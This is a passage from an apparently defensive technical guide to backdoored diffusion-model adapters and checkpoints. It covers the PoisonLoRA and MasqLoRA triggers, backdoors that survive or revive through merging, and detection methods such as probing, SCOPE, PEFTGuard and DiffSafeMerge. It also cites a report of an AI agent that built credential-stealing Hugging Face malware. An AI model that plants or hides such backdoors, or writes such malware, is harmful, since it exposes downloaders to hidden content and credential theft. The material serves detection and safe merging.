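FaceHugger could affect someone who loaded a whole repository through Diffusers, even if all its weights were in safetensors. Someone who downloaded only a safetensors adapter and loaded it onto a checkpoint they already had would not have received the attacker's Python file.

Version 0.38.0 doesn't protect people who turn on `trust_remote_code` themselves. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes fake language models that JFrog found on 24 November. Their Python files were designed to steal credentials from anyone who loaded the models with that setting on. One repository had no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning about it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

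### Clean files with backdoored weights

These scanners all look for malicious code, but a backdoor is in the values of the weights. Every scan of a backdoored "cool car" adapter saved as safetensors can correctly find no malicious code, and the adapter will still draw a cat.

| File | Can opening it run code? | Can it contain an image backdoor? |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle checkpoint, adapter or embedding | Yes, unless the loader blocks it | Yes |
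| Safetensors checkpoint, adapter or embedding | Not by itself | Yes |
| GGUF checkpoint | Not by itself, but it can carry a program for something else to run | Yes |
| Repository with its own Python files | Yes, if the user allows it or the software has a flaw | Yes, in its weights |

Converting a pickle adapter to safetensors removes the instructions that run when the file is opened, but normally copies the weights exactly, so a backdoor in the weights survives. A clean scan of a safetensors adapter does not show what images it will make. Finding that out requires generating images with the adapter or analysing its weights.

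## Testing a single adapter for hidden behaviour

A tester can check an adapter for hidden behaviour by generating images with it or by analysing its weights. The available tests take from a few seconds to several days of computer time. Each test examines only one file, so none can set off a backdoor that needs a second file to trigger it.

### Sample images

On a graphics card that makes an image every two seconds, 300 sample images take ten minutes. If an adapter shows something unwanted with probability $p$ on prompts of a certain kind, the chance that $n$ images all look fine is $(1-p)^n$. With 95% confidence, the tester can rule out any $p$ that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The upper limit is therefore

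$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 300 images contain nothing bad, the upper limit on the adapter's rate of bad images is about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 images, or 100 minutes. The limit is higher if an automatic judge misses bad images. The judge that Chen and colleagues used found 86% of the sexual images, which would raise the limit after 300 images to about 1.2%.

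The limit applies only to prompts like the ones the tester used. An adapter that draws a Nike logo in 92% of images when the prompt contains "sportswear" will pass if none of the 300 prompts contains that word or a closely related one. Making more images from the same prompts won't reveal the trigger, so 300 different prompts are better than 30 prompts with ten images each. About half should include the adapter's activation word, which can strengthen or weaken a backdoor. The publisher's example prompts are the least useful, since an attacker would have made sure they produce normal images.

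It also helps to make each image twice from the same starting noise, once with the adapter and once without. This doubles the time to 20 minutes, but the tester can then look for any change the adapter's description doesn't explain, instead of guessing the target in advance.

### Changing the scale and the sampler

Some backdoors appear without their trigger more often at unusual settings. Chen and colleagues' web-address backdoor appeared in up to two-thirds of images when the adapter's scale was above 1.0, so it is worth generating the sample again at 1.3 or 1.5.

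The choice of sampler also made a difference to their logo backdoor. They made 100 images with each of five common samplers on each hub. These are the accidental activation rates:

| Sampler | Civitai | LibLib |
|---|---|---|
| Heun | 8% | 19% |
| DDIM | 9% | 12% |
| Euler a | 10% | 16% |
| DPM++ | 23% | 26% |
| LMS | 24% | 27% |

Switching from Euler a to LMS on Civitai raised the rate at which the logo appeared from 10% to 24%, a larger difference than chance would normally produce with 100 images per sampler. DPM++ and LMS also had the highest rates on both hubs. For a 95% chance of seeing the logo at least once, a tester needs 29 images at a rate of 10% but only 11 at 24%. Most image programs let the user choose the sampler from a menu, so switching takes almost no effort.

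The tester still has to compare any logo with what a clean model draws. Chen and colleagues don't report the clean model's rates for each sampler, so the tester should run the base model without the adapter, using the same samplers.

The web address never appeared by accident with any of the five samplers, so changing the sampler would not have exposed that backdoor. On LibLib, LMS made the backdoor slightly harder to find, because the address appeared in 77% of images with the trigger, compared with 100% for DDIM. The researchers didn't run the secret-string attacks on the hubs, and the sampler's effect on those attacks is unknown.

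### Comparing a copy with its original

A tester who has the original of a known adapter can subtract it from a suspect free copy in seconds. The tester should compare the products $BA$, since the same weight change can be stored with different $A$ and $B$. PoisonLoRA's secret-string attack edits only the cross-attention key and value matrices of a finished adapter, so the difference would be zero everywhere else, which would be very unusual for an independent imitation.

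The pattern does not prove malice, because LoRAShield, the protective edit that a hub might apply to an honest publisher's adapter, also changes cross-attention matrices. An adapter made by concept hijacking, PoisonLoRA's other method, would differ from the original throughout, because the attacker trains it from scratch to copy the style.

### Semantic probing

Lyu and colleagues suggest a test for backdoors like their own MasqLoRA, which gives a phrase such as "cool car" the meaning of "cat". The tester takes pairs such as "car" and "cool car" and measures how similar their vectors are in the base model. The tester then loads the adapter and measures again. For a word $w$ placed before "car", the drop in similarity is

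$$D(w) = \cos(h_{\text{car}}, h_{w\,\text{car}}) - \cos(h'_{\text{car}}, h'_{w\,\text{car}})$$

where $h$ is a vector from the base model and $h'$ is the corresponding vector with the adapter loaded.

Suppose that in the base model, "car" has a similarity of 0.98 to "cool car" and 0.60 to "cat". If the backdoor moves "cool car" almost exactly onto "cat", the similarity between "car" and "cool car" will fall to about 0.60, so $D$ will be about 0.38. The similarity between "car" and "shiny car" might fall only from 0.97 to 0.95, the kind of small shift that ordinary training causes. The tester doesn't need to know the target, because the large drop shows that "cool car" has lost its usual meaning.

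Lyu and colleagues found this sudden drop at "cool" in both the text encoder and the denoiser of a backdoored Stable Diffusion 1.5 adapter. A clean adapter stayed close to the base model. They report no tests beyond this one trigger, and they give neither a threshold for a suspicious drop nor a count of false alarms among ordinary adapters.

False alarms seem likely. An adapter's activation word is supposed to gain a new meaning, so it may show a large drop even when the adapter has no backdoor. A tester would therefore have to generate images with the phrases that changed most.

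The test should be hard for a MasqLoRA-style attacker to avoid, because the attack works by moving the phrase's vector. The drop in similarity would be smaller if the target were close to the ordinary meaning, such as a truck instead of a car. But text-encoder probing can't find PoisonLoRA's secret-string attack, which leaves the text encoder unchanged. If an adapter contains no text-encoder weights, no pair's similarity will change. Probing inside the denoiser could still find a changed response, but only if the tester tried the right string.

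### Recovering what an adapter mainly draws

An adapter's weights can also suggest which prompts to try. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents SCOPE, a method for adapters whose publishers have hidden or misdescribed the subject. SCOPE needs only the adapter and a compatible base model.

SCOPE starts from the fact that a low-rank change responds to only a few directions in its input. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, finds these directions $v_j$ and a strength $\sigma_j$ for each. If $z$ is the vector for a piece of text, the size of the adapter's response to it is given by

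$$\lVert BAz \rVert^2 = \sum_j \sigma_j^2 (v_j^\top z)^2$$

The adapter responds most to text that lines up with its strongest directions. SCOPE keeps the two strongest directions at each layer that receives text and scores words and common phrases against them. It then combines the highest-scoring ones into prompts and improves those over 100 rounds of selection and mutation, all without generating an image.

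The second stage generates images from a shortlist of prompts, with and without the adapter. SCOPE discards prompts whose images vary more with the adapter than without it. It then favours prompts whose images resemble those from the other shortlisted prompts and differ from the base model's. The published settings limit the shortlist to 48 prompts, with five pairs of images each, so this stage takes at most 16 minutes at two seconds an image. Qiu and colleagues did not measure the running time of the whole method.

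SCOPE was tested on 164 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, 48 from public hubs and 116 trained for the study. Each adapter's score was one minus the cosine similarity between images generated from the recovered prompt and reference images of the true subject, so lower is better. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 adapters with readable activation words, SCOPE averaged 0.114, while the best competing method that also received no hints averaged 0.383.

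The recovered prompts often contained the activation word or pieces of it. For an invented person called Elise Rowan, the prompt was "elise rowan elsanne else". For the game character Chun-Li, it included "chunligirl".

The search did worse on adapters trained with a meaningless string instead of a name. The average rose from 0.129 to 0.252, still under the 0.3 limit that Qiu and colleagues use for a pass. For invented faces on SDXL, the average was 0.358, so the search typically failed. Qiu and colleagues also trained adapters to spread their response across more directions, which should make the search harder. Of those that could still draw their subject, the search missed only 4%.

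SCOPE searches for one dominant subject, so it might miss a backdoor. It would suit an adapter that is labelled as anime but actually generates explicit images, but with an anime adapter that has a hidden second behaviour, it might produce only anime prompts. If Liu and Zhang are right about how training plants a backdoor, the trigger should leave its own direction in the weights, and a search beyond the strongest two directions might find it. Qiu and colleagues did not test this, and they warn that a failed search isn't evidence that an adapter is harmless.

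Chen and colleagues cite an earlier paper on the same problem, *Uncovering activation keys in the dark*, which was submitted anonymously to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. They adapted its method to search for triggers, but the results, described below, were disappointing.

A tester who already suspects a particular target could use PAIA, a method from *What Lurks Within?* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2025). It checks whether a model has learned a concept that the tester names and illustrates with a few pictures. PAIA compares how the base and fine-tuned models remove noise late in the process, when the prompt has little influence, so the tester needs neither a working prompt nor generated images.

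PAIA was over 90% accurate on 320 models that its developers trained and 690 from Civitai, and it was 18 to 40 times faster than earlier methods. Qiu and colleagues rebuilt it and measured 95% accuracy, and their version found every true concept.

Those tests covered celebrities, cartoon characters and similar subjects that the models were trained to draw. PAIA might detect a backdoor trained on pictures of a new subject. It would probably miss PoisonLoRA's secret-string attack, which teaches the denoiser no new pictures and only connects a string to something the base model can already draw. PAIA ignores the prompt, which helps when looking for a hidden subject, but this backdoor acts only through the prompt.

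### Trying words one at a time

The most direct way to look for a trigger is to try every candidate. At two seconds an image and one image per candidate, the times are:

| Candidates | Number | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 common words | 10,000 | 5.6 hours |
| All ordered two-word phrases from that list | 100 million | About 6 years |
| All eight-character strings from a standard keyboard | 6.6 quadrillion | About 420 million years |

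An overnight run can test most single words that people type, but there are too many phrases of two ordinary words to test in that time. The search for a secret string has no practical limit, because the attacker can make the string as long as they like.

If the adapter draws cars, the tester can put each of the 10,000 words before "car", which also takes 5.6 hours and includes "cool car". The word list doesn't have to contain the exact trigger, since Liu and Zhang found that most fragments and close relatives of a trigger also set off the backdoor. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* makes a similar point about language models, where a set of test prompts is useful only if it overlaps the trigger's neighbourhood.

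One image per word will miss some working backdoors. If the trigger works 90% of the time, one image has a 10% chance of missing it. Generating a second image per word lowers that to 1% but takes a second night. Trying each word with and without the activation word doubles the time again.

A person also has to check the images that an automatic judge marks as suspicious. If the judge wrongly marks 1% of the images, that person has to look at 100 false alarms after the first run. That is manageable for one adapter but not for every file a hobbyist downloads.

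Semantic probing can extend the search to phrases, because encoding text is much faster than making an image. If a graphics card encodes 5,000 short phrases a second, it can get through all 100 million two-word phrases in 5.6 hours, whereas making an image for each would take six years. The tester would then make images only for the phrases whose meaning had changed most. This would work for backdoors that change the text encoder, such as MasqLoRA, but even a tiny false-alarm rate among 100 million phrases would leave a long list of phrases to test.

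Several published defences judge whether a particular prompt has set off a backdoor. Lyu and colleagues argue that using them to audit an adapter would require trying an enormous number of prompts. Such a defence could suit an online service, which can check each prompt as a user enters it.

### Letting a program choose the words

Chen and colleagues tested an automated search against PoisonLoRA. It begins with 20 prompts of up to three words, taken from ordinary English text and from tags in the adapter's metadata. Each prompt gets a score:

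$$F = \tanh\bigl(-1.5\,D_{\text{adapter}} + (1 - S) + 1.3\,D_{\text{base}}\bigr)$$

$D_{\text{adapter}}$ is how much the images vary with the adapter loaded, $D_{\text{base}}$ is how much they vary without it, and $S$ is the similarity between the two sets. A prompt scores highly if its images vary widely without the adapter but are nearly identical with it, and the two sets look different. A trigger that always produces the same logo should score highly. The program keeps the best prompts, swaps or changes words in them, and repeats the process 200 times.

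Chen and colleagues ran the search on two altered copies of a fantasy-landscape adapter, one with the logo and one with the web address. It took more than 24 hours on an A800, a data-centre graphics card, and found neither trigger. The best prompt for the logo was "stupid, issue, spare", which produced images of people in casual street clothes. They interpret the clothes as leakage from the "sportswear" trigger but don't mention a logo.

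The result for the web address was better. The prompt "recovery, beating, statistics" produced stray text, including a fragment that resembled the address. An attentive person might have found the fragment suspicious without knowing what triggered it.

The score is weak evidence because it rises whenever an adapter changes images strongly and consistently, as a clean style adapter also does. Images from the best prompts had the adapter's advertised style even though the prompts didn't contain its activation word, so the style may account for part of the score. Chen and colleagues don't report scores for clean adapters, which are needed to decide what score should count as suspicious.

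The program could have made up to 80,000 images, since it could run 200 rounds of 20 prompts and made ten images with the adapter and ten without it for each prompt. Both triggers were single words in the program's vocabulary. Testing 10,000 words one at a time would have taken a fraction of the images and found either trigger if it was among those words.

Neither approach is promising for secret strings. A search that improves step by step needs some prompts to be nearly right, and a meaningless string may not be close to any ordinary words. Chen and colleagues did not run the search on secret strings.

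### Detectors that read only the weights

A detector that recognises backdoors from an adapter's weights would avoid the problem of unknown triggers. Chen and colleagues tried PEFTGuard, which uses the weights to classify an adapter as clean or poisoned. They trained it on 200 clean and 200 poisoned adapters and tested it on 100 others, half of them clean.

This test takes the longest to prepare because the detector needs a training set of adapters. At the training speeds Chen and colleagues measured, 200 clean adapters would take about 16 hours and 200 hijacked ones 55 to 82 hours, though secret-string edits are much quicker. The trained detector can check a new file without generating any images.

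PEFTGuard's best accuracy was 84% when the poisoned test files had the same targets as those in training, and 78% when the targets were new. It classified every file as clean when it read only the query attention matrices. With each of the other combinations of attention matrices, it detected all 50 poisoned files, and its only errors were false alarms.

PEFTGuard's 84% accuracy therefore means it wrongly flagged 16 of the 50 clean files, or 32%. At that rate, scanning 10,000 adapters that include ten poisoned ones would produce about 3,200 false alarms along with the ten real cases, so only about one flagged file in 320 would contain a backdoor. With new targets, PEFTGuard flagged 22 of 50 clean files, which would mean about 4,400 false alarms among the same 10,000 adapters.

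These estimates are rough because they come from only 50 clean and 50 poisoned files. The true false-alarm rate for known targets could plausibly be between 21% and 46%. Even though all 50 poisoned files were caught, the true miss rate could be as high as about 6%.

A "clean" result would be more informative than a flag if the backdoor resembles those in the training set. PEFTGuard could then clear about two-thirds of the files without backdoors and leave the rest for image tests. However, Chen and colleagues tested it only on their own attacks, so it may do worse on MasqLoRA, which plants its backdoor differently. An attacker with access to the detector could also keep adjusting a file until it passed.

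Similar detectors have done much better on language models. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) calculates five statistics for each of four attention matrices and trains a simple classifier on the resulting 20 numbers. The classifier correctly labelled every unseen test adapter for three language models. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* reports that simple measures of the size of $BA$ perfectly separated clean from poisoned files in a set of 34.

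Perfect scores like these may partly reflect how the researchers made the files. If all the poisoned adapters come from a few training recipes, a classifier can learn to recognise the recipe instead of the backdoor. Thousands of hobbyists make the image adapters on a hub, using different subjects, ranks and training programs, so even the clean ones vary widely. The language-model results are a good reason to try the same 20 numbers on image adapters, though the accuracy may be lower.

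*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) reports less encouraging results from weights alone. An AI reviewer given a one-page summary of the weight changes in 48 backdoored and 48 clean adapters flagged none of them. With the same kind of summary for other fine-tuned updates, the reviewer had flagged 40 of 47 backdoored ones and no clean ones. Both adapter designs changed only attention layers, which left one of the summary's tables empty.

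When the reviewer instead received a page comparing the models' outputs, it flagged 41 of the 48 backdoored adapters and one clean adapter. A simple script using the same comparison caught 25 of the backdoored adapters, with no false alarms. For an image adapter, the equivalent is a set of paired images made with and without the adapter, and some of the prompts would still have to trigger the backdoor.

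## Merging models: when a backdoor survives and when it fades

A backdoor in an adapter or checkpoint can fade after a merge or keep working in every image. Much depends on the backdoored file's weight in the merge, which anyone who knows the merge settings can calculate.

### The arithmetic of a merge

Let $\theta_0$ be the weights of a base model and $\theta_i$ the weights of a checkpoint that somebody trained from it. The common merges all fit one formula:

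$$\theta = \theta_0 + \sum_i \alpha_i(\theta_i - \theta_0)$$

The difference $\theta_i - \theta_0$ contains everything that training changed in checkpoint $i$, including any backdoor. The merge keeps a share $\alpha_i$ of that change.

AUTOMATIC1111, a web interface for Stable Diffusion, has a "weighted sum" option that merges checkpoints $A$ and $B$ into $A(1-M) + BM$. At $M = 0.5$, the merge keeps half of each checkpoint's change from the base model. The "add difference" option calculates $A + (B - C)M$, where $C$ is normally the base model that $B$ came from. At $M = 1$, this merge keeps all of both checkpoints' changes.

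ComfyUI Wiki's *ComfyUI Model Merging Examples* uses the second method to make a checkpoint capable of inpainting, which means redrawing part of a picture. The user subtracts the base model from an inpainting model and adds the difference to the other checkpoint. Any backdoor in the inpainting model would carry over at full strength.

Repeated averaging quickly dilutes a backdoored checkpoint. If it goes through five successive 50:50 averages with clean checkpoints, its share of the merge falls to 50%, 25%, 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.1%. The order matters because each new file enters at 50%, so a backdoored file that joins at the fifth step has a share 16 times as large as one that was there from the start.

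Dilution is slower when the ingredients share ancestors. Suppose file $X$ makes up 20% of a merge, and somebody mixes 50% of that merge with 20% of $X$ and 30% of an unrelated checkpoint. The share of $X$ rises from 20% to 0.5 × 20% + 20%, or 30%. This could easily happen with families of merges like ClearPalette and SugarPalette, which reuse the same ingredients.

A single percentage may not describe the whole merge, because ComfyUI can use different ratios for the input, middle and output blocks of the denoiser. A source file might have a 20% share in one block and 80% in another.

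### Merging and baking adapters

A tool that merges two adapters can combine the products $B_1A_1$ and $B_2A_2$ with weights the user chooses. One way is to concatenate the matrices into a larger adapter. According to Hugging Face's *PEFT welcomes new merging methods*, the new adapter behaves as if both originals were active at those weights.

Averaging the $A$ and $B$ matrices separately gives a different result:

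$$\tfrac{1}{2}(B_1+B_2)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}(A_1+A_2) = \tfrac{1}{4}(B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1)$$

Only a quarter of each adapter's change remains, and the last two terms belong to neither adapter. *LoRA Merging with SVD* reports that such cross-terms interfere with the merged adapter's performance. They might disrupt a backdoor, but they would also degrade the advertised styles.

Merging tools also differ in how they handle the merge weights a user enters. Some rescale them to add up to 1, so entering 1 and 1 gives half of each adapter. Others use them as entered, so the same input adds both adapters at full strength.

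Baking an adapter into a checkpoint means saving $W + sBA$ as the checkpoint's new weights. *model tools*, a documentation page for a set of training scripts, describes a script that can either do this or merge several adapters into one. Hugging Face's *Merge LoRAs* recommends baking, which it calls fusing, to save time and memory. Baking makes the scale $s$ permanent, so people who download the checkpoint can't turn the adapter down or off.

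A merge can also lose part of an adapter. MasqLoRA, the attack that gives "cool car" the meaning of "cat", depends on changes to the text encoder. If someone merges such an adapter into a checkpoint but publishes only the denoiser, those changes are lost, which would probably break the backdoor. PoisonLoRA's secret-string attack would survive this, because all its changes are in the denoiser.

### How much of its change a backdoor needs

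Averaging a backdoored adapter 50:50 with another can cut the backdoor's success rate by much more than half. The average reduces the adapter's change just as a scale of 0.5 would, and Chen and colleagues measured how well PoisonLoRA's backdoors work at different scales. With an altered oil-painting adapter, the web address appeared in 0% of images at scales of 0.5 and 0.6, 14% at 0.7, 72% at 0.8 and 100% at 0.9. One 50:50 average should therefore be enough to disable this backdoor.

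Other targets still appear at lower scales. At a scale of 0.5, the Nike logo appeared in 32% to 54% of images, depending on the adapter, and bloody imagery in 8% to 30%. The logo figures include any logos the clean models would draw anyway. Chen and colleagues didn't test scales below 0.5, so there is no measurement of what would remain after several averages.

A backdoor that has stopped working is still in the weights, and a later merge can bring it back. Suppose two checkpoints each contain half of the oil-painting adapter's change, and neither draws the web address. If somebody combines them with "add difference" at $M = 1$, using the original base model as $C$, the two halves add up to the full change, and the backdoor should work again.

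### Two PoisonLoRA tests that seem to disagree

Chen and colleagues tested merging in two ways. In one test, they merged the altered oil-painting adapter with a clean adapter that draws anime girls, at three ratios. The table gives attack success rates for prompts containing the trigger:

| Altered : clean | Web address, trigger alone | Web address, with the altered adapter's activation word | Web address, with the clean adapter's activation word | Sexual images, trigger alone |
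|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 0.66 | 82.8% | 98.6% | 87.6% | 88.0% |
| 1 : 1 | 76.0% | 97.6% | 74.0% | 80.4% |
| 1 : 1.5 | 29.4% | 75.2% | 21.8% | 46.4% |

In the other test, Chen and colleagues merged an altered adapter with a clean one, then merged the result with more clean adapters, one at a time. They made 100 images on Civitai for each stage they reported, and the logo and the web address both appeared in every image. They describe five successive merges, but they name five adapters, including the altered one, and report stages two to five, which would fit four merges.

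Success fell to 29.4% with one clean adapter in the first test but stayed at 100% with several in the second. The explanation depends on how Chen and colleagues merged the chain, which they describe only as using an "equal merge ratio". If they averaged 50:50 each time, the altered adapter's weight after four merges would be 6.25%. If they averaged all five adapters equally, it would be 20%, and if they added them all at full strength, it would still be 100%.

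The paper's scale measurements make it very unlikely that the researchers averaged the adapters. The web-address backdoor in the oil-painting adapter did nothing at a scale of 0.5, but it worked in every image from the first reported stage onward. The researchers probably added each adapter at full strength, unless they raised the scale of the merged file afterwards, which the paper doesn't mention.

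The same reasoning applies to the two-adapter test. If a 1:1 ratio had meant half of each, the web address should have almost disappeared, but it appeared in 97.6% of images with the activation word. So the altered adapter seems to have stayed at 1.0 throughout while the clean one rose from 0.66 to 1.5. If so, the fall to 29.4% came from the clean adapter overpowering the backdoor, whose own weights never shrank.

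The two tests also used different prompts. The 29.4% is for the trigger alone, but Chen and colleagues normally include the activation word when measuring the logo and web-address attacks. With that word and at equal strength, the two-adapter test gave 97.6%, close to the chain's 100%. Both tests then show that a PoisonLoRA backdoor survives when people add adapters at ordinary strength.

The chain is therefore good evidence about adding adapters but almost none about averaging them. Chen and colleagues compare the backdoor's spread through community merges to that of a virus. The comparison fits merges that keep each component at full strength, but a chain of 50:50 averages would probably lose the web address at the first step.

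The altered adapter's activation word makes such a difference because the backdoor was trained on captions that included it. At 1:1.5, adding that word raised the success rate for the web address from 29.4% to 75.2%, while the clean adapter's word lowered it to 21.8%. The secret string for sexual images wasn't trained using captioned pictures, and its success rate at that ratio stayed between 46% and 53% whichever activation words the prompt contained.

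Merging also changed how often the backdoors activated by accident. In the chain, the logo appeared without its trigger in 7% of images at stage two, 14% at stage three and 0% at stages four and five. Chen and colleagues suggest that more merging can make a backdoor stealthier. A tester who checked only the last merge for stray logos would have found none in 100 images, even though the trigger still worked every time.

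The paper doesn't show how much PoisonLoRA's training against shifted weights contributed to these results. Measuring this would require merging a working backdoor trained without it, but the researchers' ordinary poisoned adapters hardly worked even before merging.

### Stacking several MasqLoRA adapters

Lyu and colleagues tested MasqLoRA by loading up to four adapters at once on Stable Diffusion 1.5:

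| Adapters loaded | Object backdoors: success | Object backdoors: prompt match | Style backdoors: success | Style backdoors: prompt match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 31.2 | 81.4% | 30.6 |
| 2 | 96.8% | 31.1 | 77.2% | 27.3 |
| 3 | 94.5% | 30.8 | 68.7% | 25.9 |
| 4 | 91.6% | 27.3 | 65.5% | 23.4 |

The prompt-match score, which measures how well images from ordinary prompts fit their descriptions, fell by about a quarter with four style adapters. Lyu and colleagues blame conflicts between the styles. A user would probably notice the poor images and remove an adapter or reduce its scale, which might also weaken the backdoor.

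The paper calls the stacked files "MasqLoRAs", so all four apparently had backdoors. It doesn't specify whether they shared a trigger or whether the success rate covers one target or several. If they shared a trigger and target, the extra adapters could have strengthened the backdoor. The figures are therefore a poor guide to the more likely situation, in which one backdoored adapter is stacked with three clean ones. PoisonLoRA's tests are closer to that situation.

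### Backdoors built to survive averaging

An attacker can design a backdoor in advance to survive merging. *BadMerging* (2024) introduced an attack on image-recognition models in which a single bad model can compromise a merge even if the attacker doesn't know the merge settings. As *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) describes it, the attacker finds a trigger that is robust to merging, then trains the backdoor on blends of features from clean and poisoned models so that it works even when only part of it is left.

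Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DiffSafeMerge*, tested BadMerging and three other attacks, BadDiffusion, UIBDiffusion and VillanDiffusion, on diffusion models. Their models are unconditional, meaning they take no prompt and produce pictures like those they trained on. The trigger is a pattern in the starting noise, meant to make the model produce a particular picture of a hat or a cat. One set of models was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures of ten kinds of objects and animals, and the other on the celebrity portraits in CelebA-HQ.

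The researchers tested 14 merges, each a 50:50 average of two checkpoints. Some combined a backdoored checkpoint with a clean one, and others combined two backdoored checkpoints with different targets. In ten of the 14 merges, no image generated with a trigger showed a backdoor target.

BadMerging accounted for three of the other four cases, with success rates of 100%, 100% and 48%. It failed completely in its remaining case. The other attacks had a success rate of 0% in nine of their ten cases and 0.2%, or two images in 1,024, in the tenth. The merge rule and the shares were the same throughout, so this is the clearest evidence that preparing a backdoor for merging helps it survive averaging.

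The two 100% cases may be less alarming than they seem, because anyone who looked at a few ordinary pictures from them would have thrown the merged models away. Zhang and colleagues measured picture quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares generated pictures with real ones and is lower for better pictures. Averaging two clean CIFAR-10 models gave an FID of 50, but the two BadMerging merges scored 429 and 434 without any trigger.

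The 48% case, with two backdoored CelebA-HQ models, is more worrying because image quality wouldn't have revealed the backdoor. Its FID of 141 falls between those of the two comparable merges whose backdoors had disappeared (82 and 186).

Combining models without averaging their weights can preserve even an ordinary backdoor. Zhang and colleagues also ran two backdoored CIFAR-10 models side by side and blended their predictions at each step to imitate a method called MaxFusion. The hat appeared in 93% to 100% of triggered images with all four attacks, including the three that averaging had reduced to 0.2% or less. Both models kept all their weights, including those that encoded the backdoors.

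### DiffSafeMerge: shrinking the suspicious parts

DiffSafeMerge is a procedure for merging models when the user doesn't know which one is backdoored or what its trigger is. It requires the separate models, a trusted copy of their base model and a few clean images (eight for CIFAR-10, four for CelebA-HQ).

The procedure goes through every block of every ingredient:

1. It builds the merge twice, once complete and once without that ingredient's change to that block. It repeats this at ratios of 25:75, 50:50 and 75:25.
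2. It adds noise to the clean pictures and compares the noise that the two versions predict. Call the difference between their predictions $d$.
3. It disturbs the noise with four kinds of artificial pattern, such as patches and textures, and measures the difference between the predictions again. Call this $d'$.
4. It scores the block as suspicious if the disturbance greatly changes its effect, in a similar direction at different ratios. It lowers the score if removing the block makes the merge worse at denoising clean pictures.

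The measure of how much the disturbance changes a block's effect is

$$\log\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d' - d\rVert^2}{\lVert d\rVert^2}\right)$$

This value is zero if the block has the same effect with and without the disturbance. The reasoning is that a backdoored block may overreact to strange patterns even if none is the real trigger.

DiffSafeMerge then reduces each ingredient's share in each block from $\alpha$ to about $\alpha(1 - \eta a)$, where $a$ is the suspicion score from 0 to 1 and $\eta$ is the overall strength. With a planned share of 0.5, a score of 0.8 and full strength, the new share is 0.1. The removed 0.4 goes to the trusted base model, because giving it to the other ingredient might strengthen a second backdoor. In a test with two backdoored CIFAR-10 models, redistributing the removed weight among the ingredients brought the attack success rate back to 100%.

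Finally, the procedure builds versions at five strengths from 0 to 1. It keeps the strongest one whose error in denoising the clean pictures is at most 2% higher than the plain merge's.

No target picture appeared in any triggered image from the resulting merges, in 3,072 images per target for CIFAR-10 and 768 for CelebA-HQ. The effect on picture quality varied widely. These are some of the cases, all with the same random seed:

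| Merge | Plain average: success, FID | DiffSafeMerge: success, FID |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean + BadMerging | 100%, 429 | 0%, 50 |
| CIFAR-10, two BadMerging | 100%, 434 | 0%, 60 |
| CelebA-HQ, two BadMerging | 48%, 141 | 0%, 142 |
| CelebA-HQ, clean + BadDiffusion | 0%, 93 | 0%, 64 |
| CelebA-HQ, clean + VillanDiffusion | 0%, 248 | 0%, 340 |

In the third row, DiffSafeMerge removed a strong backdoor with almost no loss of quality. In the last row, the backdoor had already disappeared, and the procedure only made the pictures worse. It still stayed within its 2% limit, so the denoising error does not reliably predict how the finished pictures will look.

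Pruning suspicious neurons from the merges also removed every target, but it raised the average FID to 243 on CIFAR-10 and 418 on CelebA-HQ, compared with 50 and 166 for DiffSafeMerge. Retraining the merges on clean pictures produced much better faces than DiffSafeMerge but left attack success rates of 92% and 14% in the two cases that combined a pair of BadMerging models.

### Reasons for caution about DiffSafeMerge

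Zhang and colleagues tuned the procedure's settings on the two CIFAR-10 cases in which BadMerging had kept 100%. The CelebA-HQ case, at 48%, is therefore their only test of the procedure on a strong backdoor that they had not also used for tuning.

The tests also leave it unclear whether the elaborate scoring is necessary. On one of the tuning cases, uniformly shrinking all the ingredient models' changes also removed the backdoor and gave a better FID, 52 instead of 57. Shrinking randomly chosen blocks removed it too, with FIDs from 56 to 95. Much of the protection may come from moving the merge closer to a trusted base model.

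The procedure was fragile on that same case. It worked with four or eight clean pictures, but with 16 the backdoor's success rate returned to 100%, even though more clean pictures ought to make the scores more dependable. The success rate stayed at 0% when the disturbances were only noise and patches, but it was 100% when they were only masks and textures. Someone who changed the settings slightly would therefore have little reason to expect the published results.

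A 0% success rate here means only that no image was a near copy of the target. On CIFAR-10, the triggered images from DiffSafeMerge had the same average distance from the hat image, 0.2406, for all four attacks and all three random seeds. Varied images would be very unlikely to match to four decimal places every time. The trigger may have made all the merged models produce the same image, perhaps a blank one, which would be harmless but not normal behaviour.

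The procedure took an average of 16 minutes of GPU time per merge, even with small models. The number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the number of files, so merging seven files would require over 20 times as many as merging two.

A larger obstacle for users of Stable Diffusion or FLUX is that the procedure alters the noisy image, while the triggers in MasqLoRA and PoisonLoRA are words. It might miss an overreaction to "cool car" unless it also varied the prompt, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test any text-to-image models. They also designed DiffSafeMerge for a service that can't reject a file on suspicion alone, whereas someone merging models at home can leave out a doubtful file.

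### A safe order of work for making a merge

1. **List the ingredients and keep the originals.** Record each file's full hash, its base model and any earlier merges it came from. Leave out a file if its origin is doubtful or its licence forbids merging. If two ingredients share an ancestor, add up that ancestor's shares.

2. **Test each ingredient before merging it.** Make images with each adapter at scales of 1.0 and above, with and without its activation word. A backdoor that does nothing at the planned share may come back in somebody else's merge, so a low share is no reason to skip this test.

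3. **Stack adapters before baking them.** Stacking lets the maker turn one adapter off and repeat the same image. If the combination works well as a stack, publishing the adapters separately with instructions may be better than baking them in, because users can then remove one that turns out to be bad.

4. **Add one ingredient at a time.** Save each intermediate merge and use the same 300 prompts and starting noise at every stage. If an unexpected logo or explicit image appears, the last ingredient is the first one to investigate. At two seconds per image, testing the six stages of a seven-file merge takes an hour.

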